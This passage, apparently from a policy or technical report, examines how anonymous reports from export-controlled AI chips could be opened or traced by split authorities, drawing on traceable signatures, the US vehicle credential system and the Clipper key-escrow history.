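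Suppose the chip's secret is 7 and the hour is number 2. The exponent is 1/(7 + 2), or 1/9, which equals 5 because 9 · 5 leaves 1 when divided by 11. The tag is 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. Every report from this chip in that hour has the tag 9, and in hour 3 its tag is 12. Deriving the tag from the hour does the same job as the hourly basename in direct anonymous attestation.

### Who keeps the tracing keys

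The group manager in the 2004 scheme has a copy of every member's tracing key. If the chip maker were the manager, it could trace all 100,000 chips without asking the key holders, and splitting the opening key would not prevent this.

Blazy and Pointcheval avoid the problem by separating the issuer from the opener. When a member joins, it encrypts its tracing key with the opener's public key and proves it did so correctly. The issuer stores the ciphertext but can't read it. When the opener decrypts the key for tracing agents, it publishes a proof that the key belongs to the named member. The agents can then prove each match to an outsider without handing over the tracing key.

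Benjumea and colleagues divide the power to trace among the same fairness authorities that open signatures. Separate agents then search the records. In the running example, three of the five key holders would decrypt one entry in the register.

This makes tracing dangerously easy to request. Honest key holders would notice a request for 876 million openings. With tracing keys, however, three holders could expose the whole fleet by decrypting 100,000 register entries, and those keys would also work on future reports. Key holders should therefore count releases of tracing keys separately and limit them much more strictly than openings.

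*Nicknames for Group Signatures*, by Quispe and colleagues, blurs the line between opening and tracing. The scheme is meant for payments. Each member has a public master key (u, v, w), where w = u^α and α is the member's secret. Anyone can raise all three parts to the same random power to make a "nickname", which the member can recognise and sign with but outsiders can't link to the member. With ĝ as a public element of the second pairing group, the tracing key is τ = ĝ^α, and the test is whether

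e(u, τ) = e(w, ĝ)

Here u and w are the nickname's first and last parts. A chip would have to make its own nicknames, because whoever makes one knows whose it is. Quispe and colleagues also define a new property, opening coherence, which means that if an opening identifies one member, no other honest member's tracing key can match the same nickname. Investigators therefore couldn't open a report to one chip and later find it in a different, honest chip's history.

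To identify a signer, the opener in this scheme decrypts the stored tracing keys one after another and tries each on the nickname, so opening a single chip report could take 100,000 tests. Worse, the key holders would end up with tracing keys for thousands of innocent chips. They might avoid this by applying their shares to a pairing of each stored ciphertext with the report. This would give them e(u, τ), which is enough for the test but should be useless on other reports. This fix is an extrapolation, and Quispe and colleagues leave both threshold opening and a faster search for future work. For chips, it seems simpler to keep an encrypted certificate in each report, as in the 2004 scheme by Boneh and others, so that opening never involves a tracing key.

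### Claiming and denying a report

An owner may want to prove that its chip sent a particular report, for example to show that the chip was in the licensed region that day. With an ordinary group signature, the chip would have to store the random numbers from every report to be able to do this. In a traceable signature, the chip adds a second pair, T7 = g^k′ and T6 = g^(x′k′), where k′ is another random number. To claim the report, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows x′, the exponent that turns T7 into T6. Neither the manager nor the tracing agents know x′, so they can't make the claim, and the chip's other reports stay anonymous.

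Libert and Yung's *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model* improved on this with the first traceable signature whose security proof doesn't treat the hash function as perfectly random. Their scheme also prevents dishonest members from copying someone else's claim. Each claim includes the signer's long-term public key in a hash, so the claim becomes invalid if another member replaces the signature on it with their own.

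Their tag has three parts, and each member has two secret exponents, x and y:

- T1 = g^(x·a)
- T2 = g^(y·b)
- T3 = g^(a+b)

The numbers a and b are fresh for each signature. The tracing key is the pair (X, y), where X = g^x, and the agent tests whether

e(T3 / T2^(1/y), X) = e(g, T1)

Dividing by T2^(1/y) removes g^b from T3 and leaves g^a, so both sides equal e(g, g)^(x·a). The signature has 83 group elements, about 2.6 kilobytes at the sizes Libert and Yung assume. Blazy and Pointcheval's signature has only 37 elements, which would take about 2.5 kilobytes with the pairing groups assumed earlier. If a designer accepts a proof with an idealised hash function, adding the two-part tag to the 2004 group signature might increase its size by only 96 bytes, to 432. This combination would need a security proof.

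In Blazy and Pointcheval's scheme, a member can also prove that it did not sign. A wrongly suspected owner could clear itself without involving the key holders. But a government could order every owner in its territory to confirm or deny a report, and identify the sender without an opening. Letting members prove only that they did sign carries less of this risk, since an owner who stays silent hasn't proved anything.

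### Finding 8,760 reports among 876 million

One chip sends 8,760 of the fleet's 876 million reports a year. Suppose that opening a report takes 10 milliseconds, as before, and testing it against a tracing key takes one. The options then compare as follows:

| Method | Work on one processor core | Suspect's reports exposed | Other chips' reports exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the whole year | 101 days | 8,760 | 875,991,240 |
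| Test the whole year with one tracing key | 10 days | 8,760 | 0 |
| Test one week with a key for that week | 4.7 hours | 168 | 0 |

The tenfold saving hardly matters, since even mass opening takes little computation. The key holders save more, because opening the whole year's reports would require each of the three to produce about 1.75 billion partial results, with a proof for each, whereas a tracing key takes one decryption. But the main reason to prefer tracing is that it leaves the other 99,999 chips anonymous. The agents learn only that those chips' reports did not come from the suspect, which rules out one of 100,000 possible sources for each report.

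Tracing can also continue as new reports arrive. Testing a day's 2.4 million reports against one key takes a single core 40 minutes, so that core could follow 36 chips.

Libert and Yung describe a variant by Sherman Chow that avoids the search. The tracer uses the key to recompute the tags in the chip's reports, and whoever stores the reports looks them up. This would take 8,760 lookups per chip each year instead of 876 million tests. The vehicle credentials that use hash-chained linkage seeds work on a similar principle. Chow's anonymity guarantee covers only a fixed number of signatures per member. That limit would be awkward for people but may suit a chip that reports once an hour, or about 43,800 times in five years.

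### When investigators need a history

Opening one report is enough if investigators only need to find the buyer and send an inspector to the site, or if the rule forbids a single act, such as a chip reporting from a certain country.

A chip's history is useful when a question depends on what happened over time. Suppose a chip reports "outside" on 8 December and the owner says that it left the licensed region the day before for a repair. Its earlier reports would show whether it had been abroad since March. Tracing would also help after a theft, because investigators could find every report signed with the stolen key. And if an inspector found modified firmware in a chip that always reported "inside", the tracing key would identify its old reports, and the verifier could re-examine the delays it had measured at the time.

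Tracing reveals much more than these questions require. It exposes as much about the chip as named reports would, and since chips in a cluster usually move and shut down together, tracing one chip may reveal much of the history of a thousand others. An ordinary tracing key also doesn't expire, so if the owner sells the chip, the agents can follow the buyer's reports until the chip rejoins with new keys. Some schemes let signers learn afterwards that an authority traced them, but this doesn't withdraw the key.

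*Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) uses both powers in an anonymous network protocol. The sender signs once per session with a traceable signature, and the receiver publishes in advance a rule about which messages it accepts. If a message breaks the rule, a trusted verifier identifies the sender. The receiver can then use the sender's tracing key to recognise their other sessions and refuse new ones. A receiver can't apply a changed rule to sessions that began under the old one.

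Tracing after a single violation makes sense for a website that wants to keep out an abusive user, but it would be too harsh for chips, because one "outside" report may be a measurement error. Key holders should at least open the report and check the explanation before they release a tracing key.

### Tracing keys for one week

The tracing key can be limited to a period of time. Nakanishi and Funabiki, in *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps*, designed such keys for removing members from a group. If a manager publishes a departing member's ordinary tracing key, verifiers can reject that member's later signatures, but anyone can also use the key to find the member's earlier signatures. This is unfair to a member who left voluntarily or whose key was stolen.

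In this scheme, each time period j has its own public element h_j. The tag consists of g^d and e(g^x, h_j)^d, where d is a fresh random number. The key for that period is B = h_j^x, and the tracer tests whether e(g^d, B) equals the second part of the tag. A key for one period doesn't work on another period's reports, and the tracer can't use it to compute another period's key. With the pairing groups assumed earlier, a signature would be about one kilobyte, mostly because the second part of the tag is a pairing result, which is much longer than an ordinary group element.

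Weekly keys would let investigators find out when a chip left the country without opening a whole year of its reports. They could start with a week in the middle of the year. If the chip reported "outside" that week, it left then or earlier, and otherwise it left later. They could then keep halving the remaining weeks in the same way. If the chip left once and stayed away, they would need at most six keys to find the week among 52, exposing at most 1,008 reports instead of 8,760. A chip that went back and forth would require more keys.

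The time limit applies only to the tracers. Anyone who stores x can make a key for any week, and Nakanishi and Funabiki assume a trusted manager who generates all the members' keys. Each chip could instead choose its own x when it joins and split it into five shares, one for each key holder. To make a weekly key, three holders would raise h_j to their shares and combine the results, as in threshold decryption, so nobody would learn x. The key holders would therefore have to approve every additional week. Each would have to store 100,000 shares, or about 3.2 megabytes. This design is extrapolated from the two methods and has not been tested.

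## Split identification in vehicle-to-vehicle credentials

Car makers and the US Department of Transportation have already designed and piloted the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which divides between organisations the power to link one device's messages week by week. The SCMS supports vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which cars broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Cars must sign these messages because drivers who got too many false warnings might switch the equipment off. But if a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a radio receiver could track it.

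*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that uses ordinary signatures and hides each car by giving it many certificates. Each certificate is a pseudonym that shows the holder is a registered car without revealing which one. A car has at least 20 for each week and switches between them, for example every five minutes. An earlier pilot used a new certificate for every five-minute period, or 105,120 a year. Storing three years' supply in each car would have cost too much, and over 95% would have gone unused because the average car is on the road for less than an hour a day.

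### What each organisation knows

| Organisation | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car is asking for certificates | What the finished certificates contain |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of every certificate | Which car receives it, or which certificates go to the same car |
| Each of two linkage authorities | Its own half of the data that links a car's certificates | The other half, or which car the data is for |
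| Misbehavior authority | The reports of faulty messages and the certificates in them | Which car sent the messages, or which certificates belong together, unless the others help |

A proxy server also replaces the car's network address with its own, so the registration and misbehavior authorities can't work out where the car is.

A car sends only one public signing key to get thousands of certificates. In toy numbers, again with remainders after division by 23, it works like this:

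1. The car picks the secret 4 and sends the registration authority 2^4 = 16, along with a formula for generating more numbers.
2. For one certificate, the formula gives 3. The registration authority multiplies 16 by 2^3 and gets 13. It shuffles this request with those of other cars and passes it on.
3. The certificate authority picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 13 by 2^2, which gives 6. It puts 6 in the certificate as the public key, and encrypts the certificate and the 2 so that only the car can read them.
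4. The car adds 4, 3 and 2 to get 9, the secret key that matches 6.

The registration authority knows that the number 13 belongs to this car, but it never sees the number 6. The certificate authority sees both numbers but doesn't know which car made the request. The test version of the system shuffled requests in batches of 10,000, or a day's worth if that was fewer.

### The linkage value

A car with 20 certificates a week for three years has 3,120 in total. To revoke the car by listing all of these at eight bytes each, the authorities would have to send about 25 kilobytes to every other car. Linkage values reduce this to about 40 bytes.

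Each linkage authority starts with a random secret seed for the car and hashes it once a week. If s₁(i) is the first authority's seed for week i and ID₁ is its identity number, then

s₁(i) = first 16 bytes of SHA-256(ID₁ ‖ s₁(i−1))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. For certificate number j of that week, the authority uses the seed as a key for AES, a standard encryption method, and computes a pre-linkage value:

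p₁(i, j) = first 9 bytes of [AES(s₁(i), ID₁ ‖ j) ⊕ (ID₁ ‖ j)]

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The second linkage authority computes p₂(i, j) in the same way from its own seed. Both authorities encrypt their values for the certificate authority, which combines them and puts the result in the certificate:

L(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j)

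With four bits instead of 72, the two values might be 1011 and 0110, which give the linkage value 1101. The first linkage authority knows only 1011. The other value could be any of the 16 four-bit strings, so the linkage value could be too, and the authority can't recognise the car's certificate on the road. The certificate authority sees both values, but they look random without the seeds, so it can't tell which certificates belong to the same car.

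### From a misbehavior report to the revocation list

Suppose a car claims to be three metres to the left of its true position, and oncoming cars get false collision warnings. One of them sends a report with the suspicious messages and their certificates. NHTSA (2017), the US road safety regulator, lists further contents in its proposed rule, including the place, the time and the other vehicles within range. The reporting car encrypts all this for the misbehavior authority and sends it through the proxy and the registration authority, which shuffles it with other reports to hide the reporter's route. The investigation then goes as follows:

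1. The misbehavior authority picks out certificates that look suspicious and asks the certificate authority for their encrypted pre-linkage values.
2. It asks one linkage authority whether two of these values come from the same car. The linkage authority can answer just yes or no.
3. If the misbehavior authority decides to revoke the car, the certificate authority gives it a hash of the original certificate request.
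4. The registration authority uses the hash to find the car and refuses it new certificates from then on. It doesn't tell the misbehavior authority which car it is, but it returns two encrypted identifiers, one for each linkage authority.
5. Each linkage authority uses its identifier to look up the car's seed for the current week and hands that seed over.
6. The misbehavior authority publishes both seeds on a signed revocation list.

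Every other car can now compute the revoked car's linkage values and ignore messages that contain them. Brecht and colleagues expect cars to store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. With 20 certificates per car, a car storing 10,000 entries has to compute 200,000 linkage values each week.

If the authorities publish the seeds for week 30, anyone can hash them to get the seeds for week 31, hash those to get week 32, and so on. Getting the seeds for week 29 would require reversing the hash, which would take around 2^128 guesses per seed. The list therefore exposes the car's certificates from week 30 onward but not earlier ones. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) argues for this limit on the grounds that even a justified revocation doesn't mean the driver deserves to lose their earlier privacy.

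The protection of a car's past movements has two gaps. A car revoked on a Friday also loses its privacy for the earlier days of that week, because the week's seeds cover all 20 certificates. Each linkage authority also stores the car's first seed, so the two together could compute every linkage value the car has ever had. NHTSA's proposal would have a revoked car stop broadcasting once it detects that it is on the revocation list, so that nobody can follow it, but a car with modified software might keep broadcasting.

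### Why cars do not use group signatures

Brecht and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss group signatures. *Towards Scalable Group Vehicle Based Security System* comes closest to a published explanation for rejecting them. It compares the SCMS with a system where groups of vehicles manage their own keys, calls group signatures a nascent technology, and warns that maintaining trust in them may take a lot of communication.

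A rough calculation shows why cars would struggle with group signatures. If 100 cars are within range and each sends ten messages a second, a car receives 1,000 messages a second. At 336 bytes each, the signatures of the 2004 scheme would fill nearly half of the 6-megabit radio channel. Checking them at 10 milliseconds each would keep ten processor cores busy. Neither problem arises for AI chips that report to a server once an hour, so the choice made for cars is little evidence against using group signatures for chips.

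### Planned scale and actual deployment

The designers planned for 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest existing system they knew of, which served payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion. An early version of the vehicle system ran in a government pilot, and the Department of Transportation used later versions in further trials.

NHTSA proposed in January 2017 to make the equipment compulsory in new cars. Kolleda, Poling and colleagues (2018), in *National Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Deployment Support*, reported doubts about whether the rule would go ahead, and the agency withdrew it in November 2023. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) cites a new communications protocol and a Federal Communications Commission decision about the radio band, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the credentials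 failed. But it left the system without a federal mandate to bring it to its planned size.

Commercial providers now offer the service, and *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from the industry association 5GAA, sets out policies for them. A search in December 2026 found no published figures on how many cars use the credentials or how well misbehavior detection works in practice. Detection was the least developed part of the original design. In 2018 the algorithms and the report format were unfinished, and NHTSA had considered an alternative without misbehavior reports. The SCMS is therefore good evidence that engineers can build split identification, but weak evidence that the organisations involved will identify the right devices.

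### Collusion and combined roles

Two dishonest organisations are enough to defeat the split. The registration and certificate authorities together know which certificates went to which car. The certificate authority can link all of a car's certificates with the help of either linkage authority, and the two linkage authorities can do so together. If each of these four organisations is corrupt with probability 5%, as in the earlier examples, the chance that both members of at least one of these pairs are corrupt is about 0.95%, eight times the 0.12% for a 3-of-5 threshold.

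A legitimate revocation needs all five authorities. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, 41% of attempts fail at first, the same as with a 5-of-5 threshold. Dividing the work by function is thus less reliable and less resistant to collusion than 3-of-5 threshold decryption. Its advantage is that no authority needs unusual cryptography.

The risk of linking rises if one company takes on several roles. If it ran all four, linking would be possible whenever that company was corrupt, or 5% of the time. Brecht and colleagues list the combinations that a single organisation must not run, but NHTSA's proposal left the final decision to a later policy. NHTSA had originally expected private companies, possibly a consortium of car makers, to run the system. Kolleda and colleagues also considered public ownership and a public-private partnership, and argued that every option needed a governing body.

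There is commercial pressure to combine roles. In its training course *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, the U.S. Department of Transportation advises agencies to work with a provider because running the services securely is complex. 5GAA's report lists the registration, linkage and misbehavior authorities as parts of an "SCMS Provider". The listing doesn't prove that one company runs all three, but a customer who relies on the split should ask who runs each one.

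Brecht and colleagues address the danger from insiders mostly through procedures. They strongly recommend that the misbehavior authority sign every request, that the other authorities limit how many they answer, and that auditors regularly check the logs. These rules are sensible, but a corrupt pair that already holds the necessary data can link certificates without sending any request.

van der Heijden, Engelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Blackchain*, object in particular to trusting a single misbehavior authority. They propose that several authorities decide on revocations together and publish the evidence on a public ledger. Nearby cars would first agree among themselves on what happened, and roadside units would pass their conclusions on. The proposal is a sketch with no test results, and van der Heijden and colleagues concede that it may not be feasible. It would make wrongful revocations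 easier to notice, but it wouldn't stop the two linkage authorities from tracking a car in secret.

Secure computation, which lets several parties compute a result from their secret data without showing that data to each other, might further reduce the trust required. I found no version of the SCMS that uses it, though one may exist. For example, the authorities could jointly compute whether any one car appears in at least ten misbehavior reports, and learn nothing about cars that appear in fewer. In the current design, the linkage authority sees which of its seeds each question concerns, and the misbehavior authority learns the answer for every pair it asks about. Secure computation would remove both leaks, but only if the organisations were really separate, since a company that held all the data could do the calculation without these protections.

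### Linking from outside

Reyzin, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2017) argue in *Comments on NHTSA Notice of Proposed Rule for FMVSS No. 150* that the messages themselves can identify a car, so outsiders may not need the authorities' help. Each message contains a location accurate to 1.5 metres, which is enough to identify a driveway and therefore a household. At 60 miles an hour, a car moves only 2.7 metres between messages, so a listener can easily connect the last message under one certificate to the first under the next. A car driven for an hour a day changes certificates about 84 times a week but has only 20 certificates for that week, so a listener who observes some of these changes can link most of the 20.

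In a simulation by the research organisation MITRE, receivers covering 25% of an urban area recovered the full paths of over 60% of the vehicles. Reyzin and colleagues think the study underestimated the risk because it left out several ways of linking messages. NHTSA had argued in its proposal that other ways of tracking a car might be cheaper and easier, though it admitted that some risk would remain. Reyzin and colleagues respond that licence-plate cameras need a clear view of the car and capture it only occasionally, whereas a radio receiver can follow many cars continuously. They suggest anonymous tokens instead, which would let a car sign a limited number of messages per period and would reveal its identity only if it exceeded the limit.

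AI chips could have a similar problem. If only one operator runs a certain combination of hardware model and driver version, a report that states both is easy to link, no matter how often the chip changes its certificate.

### What carries over to AI chips

The strongest argument for copying the SCMS is that a chip would need only ordinary signatures, which its security processor probably supports already. If every hourly report used a new certificate, the 100,000 chips would need about 0.3% as many certificates as are planned for cars. AI chips also cost far more than the radio unit in a car, so the maker can afford better protection for the keys, and it is practical for investigators to examine each case by hand.

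Chips in data centres could do without a revocation list. Brecht and colleagues note that cars wouldn't need one either if they had to request new certificates frequently, but they couldn't assume that cars would be connected often enough. A chip could fetch 24 certificates a day, and the registration authority could refuse to issue the next day's certificates to a chip that broke the rules. Nobody would have to publish seeds, so the chip's later reports wouldn't become linkable. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes a similar proposal by standards bodies to revoke only a vehicle's long-term credential and not its pseudonyms.

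Other features would have to change for chips. A car has 20 valid certificates at once, and an operator could pass off one chip with 20 certificates as 20 chips to hide missing ones. *SECMACE* (2017), an alternative design for vehicles, allows only one valid certificate at a time and enforces this with secure hardware, which would also suit chips. Shuffling also works less well when a few companies own most of the devices. If each chip requests 24 certificates, a batch of 10,000 requests covers only about 417 chips, which could all be in the same cluster, so the registration authority would have to mix a whole day's requests from many operators.

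Misbehavior detection is the part of the SCMS that carries over least to AI chips. Cars can check each other's claims because they share a road, but chips don't observe each other, so the evidence would have to come from a verifier or an inspector. Ignoring a faulty car's messages solves most of the problem for other drivers, and the SCMS is designed so that even the misbehavior authority doesn't learn which car it has revoked. Officials who detect a smuggled chip, however, want to know who bought it. Brecht and colleagues' paper also doesn't describe any equivalent of an opening proof. If the certificate authority returned the hash of another car's request, the registration authority would blacklist the wrong car, and its owner would have no way to prove the mistake.

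The two approaches could perhaps be combined. The registration authority would encrypt the chip's serial number with the key holders' public key and attach the ciphertext to each certificate request. The certificate authority would disguise the ciphertext with fresh randomness, which anyone can do with ElGamal, before putting it in the certificate. The registration authority then couldn't recognise the certificate, the certificate authority couldn't read the serial number, and any three of the five key holders could decrypt it. This is an extrapolation, and nobody appears to have tested it. An opening proof would show that the key holders had decrypted the number correctly, but not that the registration authority had encrypted the right one. The registration and certificate authorities could still link reports if they colluded, so a chip maker should not run both.

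## The Clipper chip and the record of key escrow

The US government also divided secrets between two organisations when it designed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip announced in April 1993. Hardly anyone bought it. Clipper is the best-known example of key escrow, in which a third party stores secret keys so that an authority can obtain them later. Anyone who proposes an opening key for AI chips will probably have to explain how it differs from Clipper.

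Clipper began as a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy a large number of the devices in return. A government document released by the privacy group EPIC (1993) mentions 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each.

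### From a court order to a decrypted call

Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* describes the system as of mid-1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

Each chip had its own permanent 80-bit secret, the unit key. A computer split this key into two components using XOR, which also combines the linkage values in the vehicle system. Neither component alone revealed anything about the key, so the scheme was in effect a 2-of-2 threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one component, and a division of the Treasury held the other.

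The two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call and encrypted the conversation with it. Each chip also sent a law enforcement access field of 128 bits, which contained:

- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum to detect tampering (16 bits)

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key", which was the same in every chip. To listen to a suspect's calls, the police would go through these steps:

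1. They get a court order for a wiretap and take it to the telephone company, which sends the calls to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls are encrypted, a special computer at the site uses the family key to read the chip's serial number.
3. The police send both escrow agents a certificate that gives the serial number and the wiretap's legal basis and duration. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is authorised.
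4. Two officers from each agent take its component out of a double-locked safe and carry it to the site on a disk.
5. The computer combines the components into the unit key, decrypts the session key for each call and then decrypts the call. The unit key of one telephone is enough for both sides of the conversation.
6. When the court order expires, the police delete the unit key and send the escrow agents a confirmation. If none arrives, the agents alert the Justice Department.

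Releasing a unit key was more like releasing a tracing key than opening one report, because the key could be used to decrypt every call the telephone made. Only the deletion rule and the audits limited its use. The escrow agents had little discretion, since the procedures required them to hand over their components once they received a proper certificate.

### Why Clipper failed

NIST received 298 comments from companies and individuals on the proposed standard, and nearly all opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected 225 of the 298, so the comments were not a representative sample.

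A common objection to Clipper was that its encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was secret. NIST replied that publishing it would let people build devices that used the algorithm without the escrow feature. Five outside experts examined Skipjack and found no trapdoor, but everyone else had to trust their review. Group signature algorithms, by contrast, can be public because each report contains a proof that the opener can identify the signer, and verifiers reject reports without a valid proof.

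Many commenters also doubted that the government could be an independent escrow agent. Both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would be the first user, and the Justice Department, which would audit the system. If each agent had a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, the chance that both were corrupt would be 0.25%, but this estimate is unreliable if one president can give orders to both. NIST answered that the choice of agents was separate from the technical standard. Officials later considered alternative agents outside the Cabinet departments, according to government answers published by EFF.

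Clipper was also expensive. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Buyers also had to pay for special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices, only some of which contained Clipper, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

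In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, published a design flaw in the Clipper chip that could let users keep the encryption while defeating the escrow. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective. The flaw made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without it, because of the cost and the difficulty of protecting a growing database of keys.

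Foreign buyers were probably the decisive problem. The National Research Council considered it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy a product that the United States had openly said it could access. American software companies feared that all their foreign customers would refuse too. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including officials, lobbyists and cryptographers. They conclude that this fear did more to end the policy than the flaw Blaze found, the court cases or the opposition in Congress.

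The interviews took place about 25 years after the events, and only a fifth of the people approached took part. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed about the role of industry and stressed court rulings and public anger over privacy. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, agreed that industry's argument was effective but said nobody had examined it closely. He thought foreign buyers might have accepted a system in which, for example, Turkey held the keys for products sold there.

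In 1996 the US government proposed that trusted private companies keep the keys instead, and it offered easier export licences to firms that developed such products. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to work on this, though some may only have wanted the licences. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. By 2000 the US government had given up on key escrow and relaxed its export rules.

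### The general case against escrow

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), by eleven cryptographers and security researchers, sets out the technical objections. It examines the risks and costs of any system that gives governments access to encrypted data, not just Clipper. When the FBI and the British government renewed their demands for access, all eleven wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) with four new co-authors. It summarises the earlier findings and adds new ones.

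Abelson and colleagues mainly argue that quick access for the police requires extremely sensitive keys that are always available. An insider may misuse such keys, or an outsider may steal them. Engineers would normally keep keys this valuable offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson's group thinks the police want access too quickly for that. The planned final version of Clipper would have let the police decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a certificate.

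Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of using a new key for each conversation and then deleting it. A thief who breaks into a system today then can't read last year's messages. An escrow key has to work on old messages, so whoever steals it can read them all. In many modern systems the same key also protects messages against alteration, so an escrow agent could forge messages as well as read them.

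Abelson and colleagues' other main objections concern complexity and jurisdiction. Every added feature can interact with others and create security holes, and secret surveillance features are especially hard to test. If the United States can demand access, China and other countries will demand it too, and somebody would have to decide which governments qualify. They call jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle.

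### Break-ins to wiretapping systems

Intruders have taken over systems built for lawful surveillance. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled illegal wiretaps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA tested switches built to meet government wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

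The largest known American case became public in the autumn of 2024, when officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telephone companies. The group stole call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of current surveillance targets to learn which of its agents were under suspicion. After the break-ins, a CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

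These incidents are strong evidence that wiretapping systems attract capable attackers. But none involved the theft of a key split between independent organisations, so they show less about how well a threshold scheme would resist attack. For AI chips, the software that delivers requests to the key holders might be an easier target than the key itself. An intruder could use it to submit false requests, or read the genuine ones to learn which operators were under investigation.

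### The case for access

Supporters of escrow see no reason why a change in technology should make a search impossible if a judge has approved it. Courts have long authorised searches and wiretaps, and Denning and Smid argue that wiretaps have been essential in many serious cases, including terrorism and organised crime.

They can also dispute the claim that escrow weakens security. Whether it does depends on what it is compared with, as the National Research Council points out. Most telephone calls in 1996 had no encryption, so a caller who switched to Clipper would have been better protected against everyone except the government. But Clipper was weaker than encryption without escrow.

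Investigators who lack an official means of access may also turn to worse methods. Kleppmann (2021) notes in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* that they already exploit undisclosed software flaws with little accountability. He accepts that the police have a legitimate need for targeted surveillance, and proposes a publicly logged access mechanism with no master key.

The evidence that encryption cripples investigations was weak for a long time. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. These figures are less reassuring now that popular messaging apps encrypt everything by default. They may also understate the problem, since the police have little reason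 to request a wiretap they expect to be unreadable. Baker still thinks that the NSA's warnings were right and that the worst consequences are yet to come.

The dispute has continued into 2026. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) reports that the European Commission has promised a roadmap this year for technologies that would give the police lawful access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Britain ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud data accessible. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users and challenged the order in court. The US government announced that August that Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers soon reported a new order limited to British users.

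### How an opening key differs

An opening key for AI chips would reveal much less than Clipper's unit keys, because it would show which chip signed a report but not what the chip computed. The closest equivalent in Clipper was the family key, which revealed the serial number of the chip behind any call. Clipper's designers guarded the identity of a telephone much less closely than the content of its calls. They split the family key between two agents when it was not in use, but the police could read a serial number without a release from the escrow agents.

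Some of the objections to escrow are also weaker for an opening key. Identifying a smuggled chip can usually wait a few days, so the five key holders could keep their shares offline. With threshold decryption, they would give investigators only the result for one report, never the key, and they could refuse a request. In a sound group signature scheme, someone with the opening key can't forge reports from honest chips.

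However, an opening key is more dangerous than a Clipper key in one respect, because it works on reports from all 100,000 chips. Each Clipper telephone had its own unit key, and a thief who wanted to listen to old calls also needed recordings of them. The verifiers may already have archived the chips' reports. After five years the archive would hold about 4.4 billion reports, and a thief with three shares and a copy of the archive could open all of them in about five days on 100 processor cores. Abelson and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems without forward secrecy. Splitting the key makes it harder to steal but doesn't reduce the damage if it is stolen.

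Most AI chips belong to companies, which have a weaker claim to privacy than people making telephone calls. A leak could still expose trade secrets or show a foreign government where a country keeps its computing power. Corporate ownership may also make an opener harder to introduce. If Jarvis and Martin are right, Clipper failed mainly because it threatened the sales of large technology companies, and a scheme for AI chips would affect some of the largest companies in the world.

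Clipper was voluntary, so criminals could use other encryption. A law could require every exported AI chip to send openable reports, and verifiers would notice if a registered chip stopped reporting. The requirement would close one gap in Clipper's design, but it would give foreign buyers a stronger reason to look for another supplier.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

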